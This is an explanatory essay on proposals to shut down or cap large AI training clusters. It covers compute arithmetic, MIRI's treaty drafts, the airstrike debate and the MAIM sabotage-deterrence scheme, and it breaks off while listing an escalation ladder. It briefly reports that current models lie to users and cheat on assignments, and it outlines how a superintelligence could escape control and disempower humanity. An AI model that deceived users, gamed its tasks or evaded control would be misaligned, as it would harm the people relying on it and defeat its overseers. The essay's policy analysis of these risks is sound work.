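# Shutting down large AI training clusters: the safety case and the security contest between the United States and China

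## What a training cluster is and why it could be shut down

A training cluster is a large group of specialised computer chips linked to work on a single job, making a new artificial intelligence (AI) model. The biggest data centers that house such clusters cost tens of billions of dollars and can draw more electricity than the city of San Diego. A handful of companies, mostly American and some Chinese, use these clusters to make the most capable models, called frontier models. Some people who study the risks of AI want governments to shut the large clusters down, or at least to stop anyone training bigger models on them, because they expect future models to escape human control. Others reply that a country that stopped would hand the lead to its rival, which in practice means the United States handing it to China. Much of this dispute depends on how many chips a dangerous model would need,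 who makes them, and how easily someone could hide them.

### Chips, clusters, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor designed to do a huge number of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's AI chips developed from graphics chips, which is why people often call them GPUs (graphics processing units). Google and Amazon design their own. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from a nonprofit that tracks the industry, gives a release price of $34,000 for Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. A single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a running microwave oven.

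One chip is of little use for frontier work, so developers use fast networks to join tens or hundreds of thousands of them into a cluster, usually inside one data center. Each chip handles a share of the same calculation and exchanges results with the others. A data center may not be a single cluster. Epoch AI's *Data centers* counts neighbouring buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center whether or not a network joins them, and a single site may run many separate jobs at once.

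Clusters are used for training and inference. Training makes a model through an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers, known as weights or parameters, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The same chips can do both, and the big companies use them for both. OpenAI split its 2025 computing power roughly evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, it used most of its research and development computing power for experiments and a smaller part for final training runs.

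This overlap complicates any halt, meaning a stop to training above an agreed size. If a halt lets people keep using today's models, a great many chips must stay on, and somebody has to check what they are being used for. Closing a cluster also doesn't delete the models it has already produced. A finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy and run elsewhere, on far fewer chips than it took to train it.

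### How big a training run is

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP. Halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives Nvidia's specification for the H100 as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, so the speed with the more precise 16-bit numbers is about 10^15 (a thousand trillion).

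Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. The result for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ from it.

Take 16 H100s, about half a million dollars' worth at the release price. Chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 50% of their rated speed:

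16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second

Dividing the size of a training run by that speed gives the time it takes. The table shows this time for four run sizes on 100,000 H100s. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose the two smaller sizes as limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The two larger sizes are estimates for xAI's Grok 4, which had the largest known run of 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

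| Size of run (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2 weeks | 3 minutes |
| 10^24 | 4 years | 5½ hours |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | nearly 2,000 years | 4 months |
| 9.4 × 10^26 (GPT-6 Astra) | 3,700 years | 7 months |

The Astra figure comes from Epoch's database via Our World in Data, which in December 2026 listed it as the highest estimate for any model. OpenAI said it had used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Those were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. If each did the work of two and a half H100s, roughly what Epoch's data imply for recent Blackwells, the run would have taken about three months at the same utilisation.

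Astra may not be the largest model. About half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest leading models, such as Anthropic's Mythos models. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that 200,000 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic for three months at 40% utilisation would perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Another LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives the same figure and says it probably applies to Mythos 5. Both posts infer the figure from the hardware a company was likely to have, so it deserves limited weight. The database's figures are uncertain too. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that even an estimate Epoch labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three, and a "speculative" one by a factor of about thirty. The ranking of Astra and Mythos is therefore unreliable, but the gap between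 what 16 chips can do and what a frontier run requires is so wide that errors of this size barely affect it.

### Why chips are the handle

AI progress also depends on data and better algorithms, but those are hard to police. A new training method can cross a border in a published paper or in an engineer's head. Chips are physical objects, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues consider their proposed agreement practical largely for this reason. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares chips to uranium, which governments learned to track in order to limit nuclear weapons. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) The comparison is useful but loose, because businesses also buy AI chips in bulk to run chatbots and other products,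 so owning a hundred thousand of them is no evidence of a plan to build anything dangerous.

Large clusters are also hard to conceal, at least at the size companies now build. As of November 2026, the largest data center by power was the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch's *AI data centers updates* puts the site's capital cost at $39.3 billion. Epoch finds such sites through company announcements, building permits and satellite images. Where it doesn't know which chips a site uses, it infers the power from the visible cooling equipment. By September 2026 it had covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to its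 *AI data centers*. Epoch did this as a nonprofit with no powers of inspection, so governments could presumably do better.

The other 56% is less reassuring. Epoch warns that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, and a 100-megawatt site is no longer small. If it had as much computing power per watt as OpenAI's newest buildings at Abilene, Texas, it would hold about 120,000 H100-equivalents. By the arithmetic above, that is enough for a run the size of Grok 4 in a little over three months. Leading chips also do about 40% more computation per watt each year, so a given run takes less and less energy.

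Chips are easier to track while they are being made than to find afterwards, because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Most of the leading designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) are American, and nearly all of them use one manufacturer, TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon and are made only by ASML in the Netherlands. Three companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) supply most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into each chip, and a shortage of this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. A government with these firms' cooperation could keep a fairly good count of new chips. The main exception is Huawei in China, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025 and relies on a separate manufacturing chain because American export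 controls cut it off from TSMC.

TSMC is now investing in factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany. That will spread production over more countries, but the same company will still control it.

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 the rate was about sixfold. Chip companies had sold some 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* includes a guess that 16 million of them were already operating. Total capacity has since grown about 2.6-fold a year, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

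Single sites have grown even faster. In March 2025 the leading machine was xAI's Colossus, with $7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts of power, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). New Carlisle now has more than three times that power. Other sites have more computing capacity, because some chips do more computation per watt. Epoch ranks Colossus 2, in Tennessee, first, and Abilene has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 megawatts, while New Carlisle has 818,000. If OpenAI could use all of Abilene for one run at 50% utilisation, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour and repeat Astra's training in three weeks. Anyone who hopes to control AI through chips therefore has more chips to find every year, and less time to react once a large site starts a forbidden run.

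### Why anyone would want to stop

People on all sides are arguing about two levels of AI: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence (ASI), which is far better than humans at nearly all of them. People already disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", though PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* (2026) also quotes him calling AGI "this blurry thing". Scher and colleagues care less about the label than about whether AI systems can take over AI research. They want to stop before that point, because each generation could then design a better successor and superintelligence might follow within months or a few years.

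The argument that superintelligence could escape human control starts from how developers make these systems. Training sets a model's weights automatically, and no one can reliably read the model's goals from them or write in the goals they would prefer. Models are also getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI point to current ones that lie to users or cheat on their assignments despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. A system much more capable than people, with goals that made no particular provision for human survival, might disempower humanity to prevent people from building a competing AI, or destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing its goals, and there would be no second attempt. The researchers acknowledge that they do not fully defend the claim that developers will fail to solve this problem in time. Their case for a halt requires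 only a serious chance of failure, and they consider even 10% unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at everything. The survey shows that the worry is common among specialists, but their estimates are opinions, and no one has a track record of forecasting events of this kind.

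The argument about dominance applies even if a state builds superintelligence and keeps it fully under control. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to speed up all military research at once, which might give that state one of two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", it could, for example, wreck a rival's power grids and other infrastructure by cyberattack while the rival's nuclear deterrent stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrent as well, perhaps because AI could locate every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or because it had made missile defence work. The winner could then decide whether the losing state survived. The paper presents these capabilities only as possibilities. But a government that feared a rival was close to such a monopoly might act without waiting for proof, so even trying to gain one could be dangerous.

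Which country gets to superintelligence first hardly matters on the first of these arguments, but matters more than almost anything else on the second. The weight people give to each argument largely explains which policy they favour. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a worldwide agreement that halts large training runs until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Others would keep the United States ahead while holding its opponents back, and slow down only from a position of strength. The MIRI paper includes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei in this group, based on their 2024 writings.

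## The case for shutting down large clusters everywhere by agreement

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who had worked on the dangers of AI for some twenty years, replied in TIME that six months would be far too short. He wrote that learning how to make superhuman AI safe could reasonably take thirty years or more, so the moratorium on large training runs had to be indefinite and worldwide, with no exception for governments or militaries.

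Under Yudkowsky's plan, governments would shut down all large clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. The cap would fall over the years, because better algorithms need less computation to reach the same ability. He considered one exception, for AI trained only on biology and not on internet text, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters.

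The most contentious part concerned countries that refused to join. If one of them built a large cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argued that they should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium, and that the nuclear powers among them should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. These proposals follow fairly directly from his premise that anyone who builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods will kill everybody, including their own side. On that premise, a large cluster in a country outside the agreement threatens the members about as directly as an armed attack would, even if the country means well.

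### The dispute over airstrikes

Some readers took the essay as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that it was not, and that he still thought the taboo against using nuclear weapons first made sense. He wanted member states to attack the data center with conventional weapons, even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons. He thought it safer to announce this policy beforehand, because a government that wrongly expected the others to back down might build the cluster anyway. He blamed both world wars on that kind of misunderstanding. He acknowledged that attacking a state outside the treaty would be extraordinary, since treaties ordinarily bind only the states that sign them, but he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He also said he did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

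The blogger titotal argued that the essay amounted to nuclear brinkmanship and that it would fail. titotal imagined Xi Jinping telling the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or lose its Silicon Valley data centers to airstrikes, and put the chance that Washington would comply below 1%, because giving in once would invite another ultimatum. The Americans would more likely speed up their research and hide their data centers. China would then have to back down or risk a nuclear war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller. titotal added that a world frightened enough to run such risks would have better options, such as spending vast sums on safety research or cutting a holdout off from chips. titotal also thought it would be wrong to bomb a country like Uganda for building a medical AI in breach of a treaty it had never signed.

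The example is a little unfair because one country makes the demand out of the blue, while Yudkowsky was describing a coalition that had already shut down its own clusters. A demand is easier to accept from someone who has done the same. But titotal anticipated this reply and pointed out that a nuclear-armed state that won't sign and won't yield to any other pressure is in the same position as the United States in the example. So they mainly disagree about that case and about how likely catastrophe is. titotal allowed that the threat might make sense to someone who, like Yudkowsky, puts the chance of doom close to 100%. Someone who puts it at 10% has to weigh a real risk of nuclear war against the small added danger from one more cluster, and could reasonably want a treaty that stops short of bombing nuclear powers.

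### From the essay to treaty texts

The essay left much open, including where the cap should be and who would set it. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Andrea Miotti (2023), then at the AI start-up Conjecture, proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP. Developers between the two thresholds would have to show that they were following safety rules, for instance through outside audits. States would meet at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved. They would also rehearse emergency plans, such as stopping a training run just as it crossed the limit.

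Miotti's treaty would ban states and companies from developing, possessing or using AI systems above the higher threshold. Read literally, that would have outlawed GPT-4, which the public was already using. MIRI's *Summary* of its later agreement estimates that GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The treaty's enforcement terms are limited by comparison. States would report suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council and negotiate in good faith about an agency to check compliance. That agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

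In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft treaty that accompanies it, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same 10^24 cap and also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The book gives eight as a clearly safe number. A new International Superintelligence Agency would run the system under a council of fifteen states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats by right, the treaty's member countries would elect the other ten, and the council would decide most questions by majority vote.

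The agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025 reuses much of this text but gives control to the United States and China. The changes show that the drafters now expected the two countries to have little trust in an agency. In the book's treaty, the agency has thirty days to object to a medium-sized training run, which is otherwise approved. The agency also keeps what it learns about the run confidential unless it finds a violation. Under the later agreement, an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve the run in writing, on the spot, and the technical staff pass everything they learn to both governments.

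### Who would decide

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. Its director could change the limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could invite some of them to become council members, but it could amend any part of the agreement without asking the countries outside it. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because no deal would work without the United States and China, and an agreement that needs few signatures can be changed quickly.

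Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and its status would be a difficulty in any agreement that China has to sign. The drafters would copy the arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors through a three-way deal with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

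Under the MIRI agreement's consensus rule, a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs the whole council's consent. As long as the council has two members, China could veto an inspection in China and the United States could veto one at home. A government that suspected a violation would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which the other side promises not to obstruct, and on its right to take enforcement action by itself. The book's treaty mostly avoids this weakness because it requires only a majority of fifteen.

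### What the agreement would ban

Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to hand over the code, give inspectors supervised access to the data and use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep adapting models that existed before the agreement, with up to 10^23 FLOP per run. The technical body could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests.

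These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the cap. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is 940 times the cap. Scher and colleagues would rather regulate what a model can do than the computation used to train it, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They set the cap below the level at which they expected danger, leaving some room for algorithms to improve.

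Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and register it for monitoring. Big data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The 16-chip threshold fits the training limits. With 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the times given earlier, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. A small hidden cluster could therefore complete a run that requires permission, but a forbidden run would take too long to be practical. A lower threshold would be safer in theory but much harder to enforce.

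Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a registered site. A factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the council could cap total production so that no country built up a stockpile.

The most unusual restriction is on research. The agreement would cover work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading a training run over unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue. The book's treaty goes further and restricts research into every kind of AI other than machine learning, whether or not it brings superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it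 unavoidable here because a cap on computation would not stop algorithms from improving.

### What would stay switched on

People could keep using the versions of ChatGPT and other models that exist when the agreement takes effect. In this respect the agreement is much milder than Yudkowsky's proposal in TIME to shut down the large clusters. Some people would go further than Yudkowsky, destroying the chips and closing the factories that make them.

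The main argument for the harsher versions is that they lengthen breakout time, which is how long a state that abandons the halt would need to build the dangerous system. If the clusters are still running, a government that expels the inspectors can start a forbidden run the same day, and 100,000 H100s pass 10^24 FLOP in under six hours. Nobody knows how much more training a superintelligence would take, so six hours is not an estimate of the breakout time, but other states might have little warning. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the chips and factories were gone. They still prefer to keep the chips, because existing AI is useful and a milder agreement is easier to get accepted, but they concede that they may have misjudged the tradeoff.

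In practice, the milder version might involve many shutdowns. The agreement requires operators to power down any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and its drafters believe owners could evade today's remote monitoring. Some large clusters would presumably have to shut down until enough inspectors were on site.

Scher and colleagues thought it safe to leave existing models running because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem capable of doing much towards building a superintelligence. They wrote this before Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and it may no longer hold. If current models can do a substantial share of AI research, a company could use its permitted chips to run them on forbidden research. Scher and colleagues say that once such a model exists, governments must control inference as well as training, and that this requires more intrusive monitoring. An agreement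 signed now would probably have to be stricter than theirs.

### Enforcement, leaving, and ending the halt

The text still allows airstrikes, but as the most extreme of many measures. If there were credible evidence that someone was working towards superintelligence, members would normally start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If those failed or there was no time, they could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber operations and the seizure of chips to military attacks on the hardware. Any member could act without waiting for the council, against another member or a country that never joined. It would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians, take no territory and stop once the danger had passed. The other members promise not to retaliate. The council would review each action afterwards, but by consensus, so the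 United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

The article doesn't exempt nuclear-armed states or address whether to accept the risk of a nuclear exchange, so it doesn't settle the case Yudkowsky and titotal disagreed about. The article also makes action easier to justify, because the definitions treat any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that trained a chatbot slightly over the limits would technically qualify, and the main protection against an excessive response is the requirement that force be necessary and proportionate.

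A country leaving the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would still be subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge North Korea as a counterexample, since it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let Washington and Beijing permanently disable each other's clusters.

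The halt has no end date and might last for decades. The drafters suggest several conditions for ending it, including a research field with a years-long record of solving AI safety problems, broad agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, internationally monitored project to build the superintelligence. World leaders might add other conditions, for instance on unemployment. These conditions do not give governments a clear pass-or-fail test, and since changes to the agreement need consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely. Another danger is that leaders who suspect a secret project might end the halt early and build superintelligence themselves.

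### Building an off switch first

Two members of the same team, Barnett and Scher (2025), had earlier asked for less in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda published in May of that year. They recognised that there was no political will for a halt and mainly asked that humanity preserve the option of one. They call this option an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring equipment that would let governments shut down dangerous AI projects everywhere if they decided to. Governments could build it without committing to use it, and one that doubts the extinction argument might still want it as protection against terrorists or a rival's runaway project.

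They compare this path, which they call "Off Switch and Halt", with three others. In one, the US government races to build superintelligence and take control of AI worldwide. In another, companies carry on with light regulation, roughly as in 2025. In the last, states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The table gives their ratings of four risks. "Lock-in" means a harmful order that becomes permanent, such as a worldwide dictatorship.

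| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and the comparison favours the halt more than it appears to. A low risk of war makes sense if the great powers have already agreed to stop, but less sense while they are trying to bring in or restrain a country that hasn't. The pair do list among the drawbacks that the halt is difficult to implement, delays the benefits of AI and isn't a complete strategy, since somebody still has to work out what to do afterwards.

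The November agreement comes with a similar gradual route as one possible path. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. Next they would set up secure channels between officials, tell each other about their most consequential AI systems every year, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after these steps, and the full agreement would follow. The last two stages would be research, which the halt is meant to make time for, and eventually building superintelligence.

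Not everyone who wants a halt favors the gradual approach. A note in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against smaller steps that only keep the option of a halt open, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

### The costs, and the replies to objections

Scher and colleagues state the drawbacks at the outset. The world would forgo the benefits of more capable AI, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might leak secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers. The United States would also give up its technological lead. American companies could keep running their better models but couldn't build anything much larger from them, and China would have time to catch up in whatever remained legal.

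They think this is worth it because the alternative is a race towards something that might kill everyone. They point out that regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison is persuasive if the 10% is roughly right. But nuclear engineers can draw on the failure rates of real components, while the figure for AI is a matter of opinion, so a sceptic can agree that a risk that large would justify strict precautions and still reject the 10% estimate.

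They reply that the present course poses a greater risk of authoritarianism. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, somewhere between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with almost no public oversight. Chip registries and inspections look modest beside that, and governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict what people may publish about weapons design. Narrow legal powers and control by several countries would limit abuse further. This is a fair answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but weaker for someone who thinks it is decades off and would be accepting the monitoring of researchers now to prevent a concentration of power that may never come. It is also slightly at odds with the table above, in which two of the same researchers rated both the halt and light regulation "medium" for lock-in. They may have been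 assuming that light regulation won't last and could turn into a US national project, which they rate "high".

The other common objection is that it would be better to pause later, when the danger is clearer and governments know more. Supporters of an agreement reply that no one can say in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model, so a plan to stop just before that run will probably fail. Once such a model exists, governments have to police everyone who runs it, which is far harder than policing a few enormous training runs. They also argue that chips keep spreading in the meantime, and that states that begin to see what AI could do for them may start building secret facilities. This seems to me the strongest part of their case.

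The longer the world waits, the harder a halt becomes to carry out, whether or not one turns out to be needed. Even someone who thinks the risk is low therefore has a reason to start monitoring early.

Scher and colleagues would prepare for a long halt, which leaders could always shorten. A short pause might be enough if AI systems could work out how to make superintelligence safe, and they allow that this might happen if companies were far more careful than they are. But they worry that AI weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem, and that stronger AI may not be trustworthy. They also accept that a pause of about five years might already reduce the risk substantially.

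### A coalition that holds the chips

In November 2025 the drafters guessed that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, they guessed, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. A halt that lasts for decades therefore has to restrain countries that never sign it.

In a post from the same month, MIRI explains why this might not require every country's signature. Members would refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines for making them, and the supply chain is so narrow that an outsider would have great trouble building its own. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out and become obsolete. Outsiders couldn't rent chips in members' data centers for banned work, because inspectors would be watching. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to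 help with banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest.

Members would get access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services, then sanctions, and eventually sabotage if they kept trying to build superintelligence.

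MIRI acknowledges several risks from countries that stay outside the agreement. They could keep improving their algorithms until a much smaller cluster was enough, although MIRI expects this to take a country with few chips many years. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a handful of emigrants might make a real difference. Companies outside the agreement could undercut those inside it, giving companies in member countries a reason to lobby against joining. Members would also have to monitor each country that stays out.

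The argument works best against a country with few chips and no chip industry. It doesn't help if the United States or China stays out, and MIRI says that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips have to join. The coalition could therefore do without most governments, but it needs both the United States and China, the two that are hardest to bring together. China matters both as a leading developer and as the country with the best chance of making its own chips outside the present supply chain.

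MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime alliance to explain why two rivals might join it. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. MIRI imagines that one power is fairly confident superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. It prefers this comparison to nuclear non-proliferation, which lets the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, because the halt would apply to the superpowers too. Alliances can also bear great costs. The Second World War took more than 40% of American GDP at its peak, and MIRI expects a halt to cost far less.

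The comparison has limits. MIRI acknowledges that the threat is less clear than an invading army and doesn't come from a hostile state. Each member of this alliance would also be one of the most likely sources of the danger, so the partners would have to spend much of their effort watching each other. Of the seven alliances that MIRI lists, from the Greek cities that fought Persia to the campaign against the Islamic State, the longest lasted about ten years, and its members faced a visible enemy throughout. A successful halt would have to last perhaps several times as long, and its members would not see the disaster it was meant to prevent.

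## The case for threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A treaty like MIRI's works only if Washington and Beijing both sign it and keep to it for decades. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in March 2025 that the two governments might deter each other without a treaty. If either rushed to build superintelligence, the other would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and since both would know this, neither would try. The three named this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union.

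### The nuclear model

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from acting by making them expect to regret it. A state can do this by threatening to punish the act or by making sure that any attempt would fail. Mutual assured destruction relies on punishment. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had so many nuclear weapons in submarines and reinforced silos that enough would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker.

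Nuclear deterrence worked only as long as both the United States and the Soviet Union stayed vulnerable. A government that could shoot down incoming missiles might think it could attack and survive, and its rival, fearing this, might attack first. Partly for this reason, the two countries signed a treaty in 1972 that strictly limited missile defences. They protected their weapons but left their cities exposed. The strategist Donald Brennan, who thought this was a terrible policy, popularised the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction.

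In the AI version, a bid for dominance takes the place of the first strike and sabotage takes the place of retaliation, but the analogy is loose. A government can wait for unmistakable evidence of a nuclear attack before it retaliates, but it has to sabotage a rival's project before the project is finished, when the evidence may be poor. Sabotage also works mainly by making the project fail, so it is a much milder threat than nuclear retaliation. That makes the threat more credible, because no state has to risk national suicide to carry it out. But a state whose project is sabotaged may lose only a data center, and can try again. Critics of MAIM have emphasized these differences.

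### Why a government would attack

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a government that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. That government is in danger whether the rival loses control of the system or uses it to dominate other states. Officials who disagree completely about whether AI can escape human control could therefore still agree that they have to stop the project. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, or that it would be controllable and wouldn't give a state a decisive advantage, has no reason to accept the argument.

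Hendrycks and colleagues give particular attention to automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They imagine a company that builds one AI as good as a world-class researcher and then runs ten thousand copies of it day and night. If this made progress ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and a rival that started only slightly behind could end the year too far behind to catch up. They also think company and government leaders in a close race could accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of the AI because coming second seemed worse. People in other countries would share that risk without having a say in it.

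*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and two conclusions. It begins with what China will expect if the United States builds superintelligence first. This is a sensible starting point because governments act on their beliefs, which could be wrong. If Chinese leaders dismiss superintelligence as Silicon Valley hype, they have little reason to sabotage anyone, however dangerous it really is. If they overestimate it, they might attack a project that posed no threat.

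The argument also relies on large AI projects being easy to find and hard to protect. Satellites can see a site that draws as much power as a city. Hendrycks and colleagues also think AI companies' security is too weak to keep out a capable intelligence service. A training run needs staff, software, cooling and a steady supply of electricity, and trouble with any of them can stop it.

A state could try to put the cluster underground. The paper estimates that building it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. The owner would have to work out how to cool the cluster underground, and would find it awkward to replace the chips with newer ones. Hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it, and a rival would have years to interfere before the site opened.

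The argument for threatening sabotage is most convincing when the target is a single huge training run that is still in progress. Once the run is over, the owner may already have copied the model elsewhere, so a rival that attacks then may destroy the data center but leave the superintelligence intact.

On this argument, great powers will disrupt a rival's project rather than let the rival gain an overwhelming advantage. Any government considering a bid for dominance has to assume that its project will be disrupted and that it will have spent a fortune for nothing, so it does better to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that this needs no long negotiation, because governments only have to recognise the situation they are in. The resulting stalemate could delay superintelligence for everyone.

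The paper is both a forecast and a recommendation. It says the world is "already approaching" this condition because states will want to sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone advises it. Its recommendations are mostly about how to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Someone might accept that governments will sabotage one another but doubt that the result would be stable, or think it would be stable if governments adopted it but see little sign that they will.

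### The escalation ladder

Cold War strategists used the term "escalation ladder" for a series of increasingly violent steps between peace and all-out war. MAIM has its own ladder, with roughly five steps:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building and how close it is.
2. Covert sabotage, which makes a project fail or perform badly without revealing that anyone interfered.
3. Open cyberattacks, which visibly put a site or the services it depends on out of action.
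4. Physical strikes on data centers.
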